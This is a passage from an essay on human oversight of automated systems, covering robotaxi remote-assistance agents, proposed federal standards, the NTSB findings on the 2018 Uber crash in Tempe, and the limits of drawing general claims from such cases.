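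In its report, Markey's office asks whether the agent lacked a US driving licence or saw outdated images. Waymo's agents in the Philippines, about half of the total, need only a local licence, and their average one-way connection delay is 250 milliseconds, compared with 150 for agents in the US. Either factor might have mattered, but the report does not show that it did, or even where the agent was. At 30 mph, a car travels about 1.3 metres in the extra tenth of a second, and the delay matters less when the car has already stopped to send an agent a question. It matters more if someone is steering remotely, but Tesla, which allows this, gave Markey no delay figures.

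There are no federal standards for this work, so each company decides how many agents to employ, what training they need and how much delay to accept. Senator Edward J. Markey has asked the US road safety regulator to investigate, and his office has announced a bill that would set standards for the agents' location, qualifications and connection speed, and require companies to report on their use of agents. Reporting would probably help most at first, because nobody outside the companies can tell whether 70 agents are enough without knowing how often agents intervene and how often they are wrong.

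### The death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with one employee, Rafaela Vasquez, behind the wheel to take over if necessary. According to *Human-in-the-Loop Is Non-Negotiable* (Brown, 2026), Vasquez was watching a video on her phone, though her lawyers said she was only listening to it.

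The NTSB published its findings in November 2019. The car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the collision, but the software repeatedly reclassified her and did not correctly predict her path. When it recognised the danger, it waited one second before braking, because Uber had built in a delay to avoid harsh reactions to false alarms. A warning sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact, too late for anyone to respond. The car's factory-fitted emergency braking was switched off while Uber's software was driving.

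The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It also found that Uber had contributed by inadequately assessing safety risks, supervising its operators ineffectively and failing to address their growing complacency. A camera recorded the operators, but managers rarely looked at the footage. The board attributed these failures to Uber's inadequate safety culture and criticised Arizona for insufficient oversight of self-driving tests.

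A few months before the crash, Uber had reduced the number of people in each test car from two to one, which saved a salary. The company explained that the second person's task had been to note what happened around the car whenever someone intervened, and that staff could do this later from the car's logs. The task therefore had a technical aim, much like the work of Presto's workers when they generated training data. But a second person can also notice that the driver is looking at a phone, a safety benefit that was never part of the job description. The NTSB found that removing this person had made Uber's weak supervision worse.

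The NTSB does not decide who is legally to blame. In March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor said there was no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. In 2020 a grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled with members of Herzberg's family soon after the crash.

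Vasquez and Uber were both at fault, but only Vasquez, the person closest to the machine, was prosecuted, so this looks like one of Elish's moral crumple zones. She could have braked, and she knew that her job was to watch the road. But Uber had asked her to stay alert for hours beside software that seldom needed help, which people do badly, and had removed the colleague who might have kept her attentive.

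Brown argues that Waymo designed its remote assistance for effective oversight, while Uber used the person in its test car as passive backup. The argument has some merit, because answering a specific question is easier than waiting all night for an emergency. However, a remote agent depends on the car to detect that it needs help. Uber's software did not detect the danger to Herzberg until it was too late to ask anyone, and the school bus incident shows that an agent who is asked can still give the wrong answer.

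### From single cases to general claims

Cases like these prove that a pattern occurs. A court found, for example, that a company had involved people in a decision but could not show that they had influenced it. The cases also show how the pattern works, in more detail than a survey could. Presto's internal messages record what executives thought the workers were for, which few executives would have told a researcher.

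But these cases cannot show how common a pattern is, because they come from a handful of companies and each became public for an unusual reason. Journalists obtained Cigna's spreadsheets, organised drivers took Uber to court, the law protected Presto's shareholders, and a person died in Tempe. A hotel that charged guests of one nationality slightly more might never attract this kind of attention. Many failures of oversight must therefore go unrecorded.

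Successful oversight is documented even less often. A remote agent who correctly tells a car to wait for a school bus does not prompt an investigation. If the bank's recruiter notices the parsing error and interviews the applicant ranked 140th, nobody sues, and the applicant probably never learns that anything went wrong.
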